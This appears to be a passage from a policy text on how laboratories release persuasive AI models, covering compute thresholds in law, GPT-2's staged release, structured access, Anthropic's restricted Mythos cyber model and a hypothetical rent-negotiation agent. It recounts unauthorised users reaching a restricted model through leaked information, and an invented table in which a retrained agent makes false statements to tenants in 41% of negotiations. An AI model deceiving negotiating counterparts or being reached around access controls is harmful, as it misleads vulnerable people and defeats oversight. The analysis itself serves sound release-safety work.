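| New York's RAISE Act | No, and it isn't yet in force | Nothing |

Google would probably conclude that a 3-point advantage among paid volunteers falls short of its threshold, since the result provides little evidence about behaviour and none about severe harm. Only the European rules on systemic risk would clearly require this laboratory to examine how persuasive its model is before publishing it. Those rules don't set a maximum persuasive effect or require the Commission's approval. A laboratory that had run the altered-model tests described earlier and compared its model with existing ones would already have much of the evidence it needs.

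If the model had been trained with ten times as much computation, it would exceed California's threshold. The laboratory would then have to publish a report about the model, but it would not need a framework because its revenue is too low. A laboratory with enough revenue to need a framework could still leave ordinary political persuasion out of it.

A more serious weakness in these laws is that computation, though a reasonable sign of general ability, can miss a small model built specially to persuade. Training a model with 8 billion weights on the same text would have taken the laboratory about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold. In the *Levers* study, a reward model made a model of that size about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model was unusually persuasive.

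People who alter a published model are even less likely to face these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 400-billion-weight model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, far more than anyone needs to make it more persuasive. A political consultancy that fine-tuned the model would therefore not have to assess systemic risk, though the bans on manipulation would still apply to any system it built.

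The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

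## Choosing a form of release and following it up

Laboratories are mostly free by law to choose how to release a persuasive model. The fullest record of a laboratory making that choice in stages comes from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, over nine months.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2 and at first published only the smallest. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared from the larger ones: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but didn't promise to publish the larger versions. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next size.

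| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model, so less open to misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, many helpful uses, early results from partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than before, no strong evidence of misuse |

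Between stages, four universities and research centres studied the versions OpenAI was holding back. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), these partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used it through a secure interface, or did both.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain surveyed people about news articles that GPT-2 had written. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group in an early test found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, but a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The researchers later automated the selection and compared model sizes. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase of 0.19 points between the last two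 as a reason to publish the full model. The increase from the 355-million version, which it had published in May, was 0.84 points, so the choice of baseline mattered here too. The surveys also measured whether people found an article credible, not whether it changed their opinions.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this output but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of one network's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect that the network was using a language model. The other partners studied bias and how well detection worked after fine-tuning.

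By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two master's students at Brown University published a full-size version. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no earlier experience with language models and the computing was worth about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he trained another version in about a week. He dropped his plan to publish it after talking to other researchers, and reported in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. By November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

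### Needless alarm or useful rehearsal

Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative, with some people accusing the company of seeking publicity. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staging had helped, because others could easily repeat the work. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Solaiman and colleagues' results weaken the claim about detection, because their best detector used a different kind of model. Training it required samples of GPT-2's writing,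 but OpenAI had already published a large collection.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, concluded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly much later and with much better models. He thinks OpenAI ran too few experiments to justify its fears; for example, it tested fake news articles but not impersonation. He also suspects that withholding the model led more people to replicate it to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, the cost of training such a model fell from $100,000 to $500 in five years, so nobody could have kept the ability scarce for long.

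The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that AI research isn't sustainable unless developers consider how people will misuse their models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release a useful experiment that had shown how many details a laboratory has to get right. The staged release also produced resources for others, including a template agreement for sharing unreleased models. The developers of Grover, a similar model, also chose a staged approach.

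OpenAI's staged release gave little protection, since anyone could download a model as large as the full version within about six months of the announcement. It was more useful as practice for later release decisions. OpenAI listed the factors it considered at each stage, such as ease of use and the chance of replication, and said that misuse of the August version could change its plans. The practice was incomplete, though, because OpenAI never said how much misuse, or which survey result, would have made it stop.

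### What nine months without misuse can prove

OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, and that several governments had experimented with such models.

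How much a silence proves depends on how likely the monitors were to notice something. If they would spot any one operation with probability p, and there were n operations, the chance that they would see none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

assuming they detect each one independently. If monitors catch half of all operations, five operations would all escape notice only 3% of the time, so seeing none is good evidence that there were fewer than five. If they catch one in ten, ten operations would all go unseen 35% of the time. It would take 29 to bring that chance below 5%. For private conversations p is probably much lower, because nobody posts them on a forum.

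A lack of reported misuse is also weak evidence about later years. Clark thinks misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people use language models without technical skill. The nine months were therefore decent evidence that unskilled people would not immediately misuse GPT-2 on a large scale, but poor evidence that its successors would be safe to publish.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that laboratories should think less about which information to share and more about how people can use a system without possessing it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The developer needs to control who can use the system and for what, and to stop people from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those limits. Both are much easier when the developer hosts the system, though structured access also includes software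 that runs on the user's machine with restrictions built in.

Shevlane's main argument is that withholding part of a system rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Without that code, the chatbot couldn't be used for anything, but a substitute found online restored every use, good or bad. He says the same of GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

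The host of a bargaining service could set different rules for different uses and customers. It might let an agent argue hard over rent but block it from falsely claiming that another tenant is interested. It might also let a housing charity fine-tune the agent but refuse a debt collector. OpenAI applied rules of this kind to GPT-3, allowing some uses, forbidding others, such as spam, and reviewing the rest case by case.

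These controls make users dependent on the host and on the host's government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the United States placed export controls on two of the company's models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals at once but could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. A tenants' advice service using one of these models to negotiate would have lost access for nearly three weeks, even mid-dispute, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

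Shevlane accepts that structured access gives developers power, and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules. He also doubts that open release spreads power evenly, and argues that making handcuffs widely available mostly helps the police, who have the legal authority to use them. This comparison fits workplace surveillance, one of his examples, better than it fits bargaining, because a tenant who knows about a negotiating agent and can run it needs no special authority to use it against a landlord.

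Staged release can also weaken outside scrutiny. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access. No such board decided who could use the most prominent restricted model of 2026.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

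The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but fixing them was much slower. In its own work on open-source software, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and 75 had been fixed by late May. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company later offered $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Defenders evidently needed help with repairs as well as early access.

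Access was also hard to control. A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. The group apparently didn't use the model for attacks. Because the weights hadn't leaked, Anthropic could still investigate and close the route.

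Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises the company for withholding details of its results and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, and some partners reported their own figures. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a previous version. But outsiders could not independently check the totals.

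Giving defenders a head start makes less sense for persuasion, because no update can protect people the way a patch protects software. The people who need protection are also harder to reach. Anthropic estimated that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so helping a few hundred organisations could protect much of the public, but lonely people and tenants in arrears have no comparable organisation acting for them.

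Giving defenders early access still has some use against fraud, because banks and messaging platforms stand between swindlers and their victims. One bank in the Glasswing programme used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. A laboratory with a persuasive model could let banks practise against it and decide which payments to delay. For bargaining, the laboratory could help advice services prepare tenants for the agent's usual tactics. Before the delay begins, it should write down what the defenders will do in either case. Otherwise, a six-month delay may leave everyone as exposed as before.

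### A small negotiation agent

Suppose a laboratory has trained an agent with 8 billion weights to negotiate rents. It pays volunteers to play tenants while one of three agents plays the landlord: the agent it plans to release, a copy retrained only to win, or the best downloadable rival retrained in the same way. The results below are invented.

| Test | Planned release | Retrained copy | Retrained rival |
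|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the surplus taken from tenants with good alternatives | 53% | 57% | 56% |
| Share taken from tenants in a hurry with poor alternatives | 58% | 74% | 65% |
| Negotiations with at least one false statement | 3% | 41% | 40% |

The planned release looks almost harmless, and even the retrained copy is hardly better than its rival against tenants with good alternatives. But the retrained copy's 9-point lead against tenants under pressure is worrying. If the surplus in each rent negotiation is £100 a month, a landlord who switches from the rival to the retrained copy takes another £9 a month from a tenant under pressure.

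Tenants could download the agent too. Suppose another test finds that the split returns to about even when both sides have it. If 10,000 tenants under pressure face landlords who switch, and 2,000 of them use the agent, the other 8,000 lose a total of £72,000 a month. If 6,000 use it, the loss falls to £36,000. The laboratory can't test how many tenants will use the agent, but landlords who negotiate every week will probably adopt it faster than tenants who negotiate once a year.

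| Form of release | Advantage here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The laboratory can refuse retraining and check for invented rival tenants | Tenants must trust it with the highest rent they would pay |
| Gated weights | Researchers and advice charities can run the agent privately | Any recipient can pass the files on |
| Delayed release | Advice services have time to prepare | Little benefit unless somebody uses that time |
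| Immediate open release | Everyone can use and study the agent at once | Landlords can retrain it before most tenants have heard of it |

On these results, hosted access is the best place to start, with free use for tenants' advisers and a review after six months. Some tenants would lose privacy, but those who won't trust a host can still run the rival. Gated weights would help a few researchers, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking the files in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With three recipients it would be about 6%.

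Several findings would change this choice.

| New finding | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an equally strong agent | Publish, since withholding would now protect hardly anyone |
| A larger test shows that the 9-point lead was mostly chance | Publish, with the results |
| A one-day pause before signing removes most of the harm | Delay release until advice services and letting websites have introduced the pause |
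| An outside team rebuilds the agent in a month for £20,000 | Shorten any delay, because it buys little time |
| Agents for competing landlords fix rents more often than the rival does | Keep the agent hosted and block contact between landlords' agents |

The laboratory should use the table with more care when a result is uncertain. If the confidence interval for the 9-point lead ran from −1 to 19, the laboratory should recruit more volunteers before deciding. This takes time, which is another reason to keep release dates flexible. Solaiman notes that staged release has no standard timetable, and that substantial research on harms usually takes several weeks and sometimes years.

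### Measures after release

Whichever form of release the laboratory chooses, it will later learn things that its tests missed. How much it can do about them depends heavily on who holds the weights.

| Measure | With hosted access | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The host can close the account of anyone who breaks it | The laboratory must find the user and go to court |
| Saying that the speaker is an AI | The host can add a notice to every conversation | Users can delete the notice, though the law may still require one |
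| Monitoring | The host can read records and spot patterns | Investigators rely on forums, platforms and victims |
| Incident reports | The host can correct or withdraw the agent | The laboratory can warn people and improve the next version |
| Stopping rule | The host can suspend the service | The laboratory can only cancel later releases |

Licences could work better for negotiation agents than for propaganda, since large landlords and lenders can be identified and have money to lose in court. Swindlers will ignore them. A licence could forbid inventing rival offers or hiding that an agent is an AI, and a cautious company's lawyers would probably insist on compliance. For gated weights, Shevlane describes software that runs only with a valid key, which can expire. He considers this less secure than hosting, and a skilled user may find a way round it.

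A bare AI label had little effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so a useful notice in a negotiation would also name the agent's client and goal, for example "I work for your landlord and will try to get the highest rent I can." A host could require this notice, but if the landlord runs a downloaded copy, the wording depends on the landlord and the law.

Detectors can't replace the notice when users remove it. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time. Suppose a platform carries a million messages, 1% of them written by AI, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 9,500 AI messages and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged messages would be written by people. This is why OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

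Platforms can get better evidence from how accounts behave. Solaiman and colleagues recommend looking at how quickly someone writes, how many accounts share an IP address and which accounts are connected. These signs remain useful after an open release because they don't depend on the model. They work best against crowds of fake accounts, but would miss a landlord who openly used a single agent.

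Incident reports need to come from the people the model negotiates with, who may have no contract with the laboratory and may not know which model they dealt with. The notice should therefore name the model and give an address for complaints. But people often don't realise they got a poor deal, as Anthropic's office market showed, so if users agree to share their final rents, the laboratory should also compare a sample of them with local prices.

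A stopping rule needs a threshold, a response and a person with the authority to carry it out. For example, the safety lead might have to suspend new accounts if the agent invents rival tenants in more than 1% of negotiations. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, auditors would have to check about 300 randomly chosen negotiations and find no cases. The laboratory can't enforce this rule on downloaded copies, so it should apply its strictest tests before it publishes any weights.

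### How release plans go wrong

In the rent example, a laboratory that tested only the planned release would have missed the retrained copy's lead over its rival. A laboratory can make the same mistake after release if it updates its hosted agent and relies on the old test results.

Stages without criteria are harder to recognise, because the developer publishes something between them. OpenAI's reports on GPT-2 contain surveys, detection tests and partners' findings, yet a reader could not have predicted from the May announcement what would lead to the November release. A laboratory can avoid this by publishing a condition with each stage, such as "we will release the next version if its retrained copy takes at most 2 points more from tenants under pressure than the best public rival does". It should also say what it will do if the version fails the test or nobody finishes the test in time.

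Restricted access can fail through neglect. CICERO's password ended up in public instructions, and the group that reached Mythos included a contractor's worker. Besides checking applicants, the laboratory therefore has to review contractors' accounts, remove access for people who change jobs, and pay outsiders to try to get in. With gated weights, it can also make small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy to trace leaks. Recipients who know their copies are traceable may guard them more carefully, though tracing a leak won't bring the files back.
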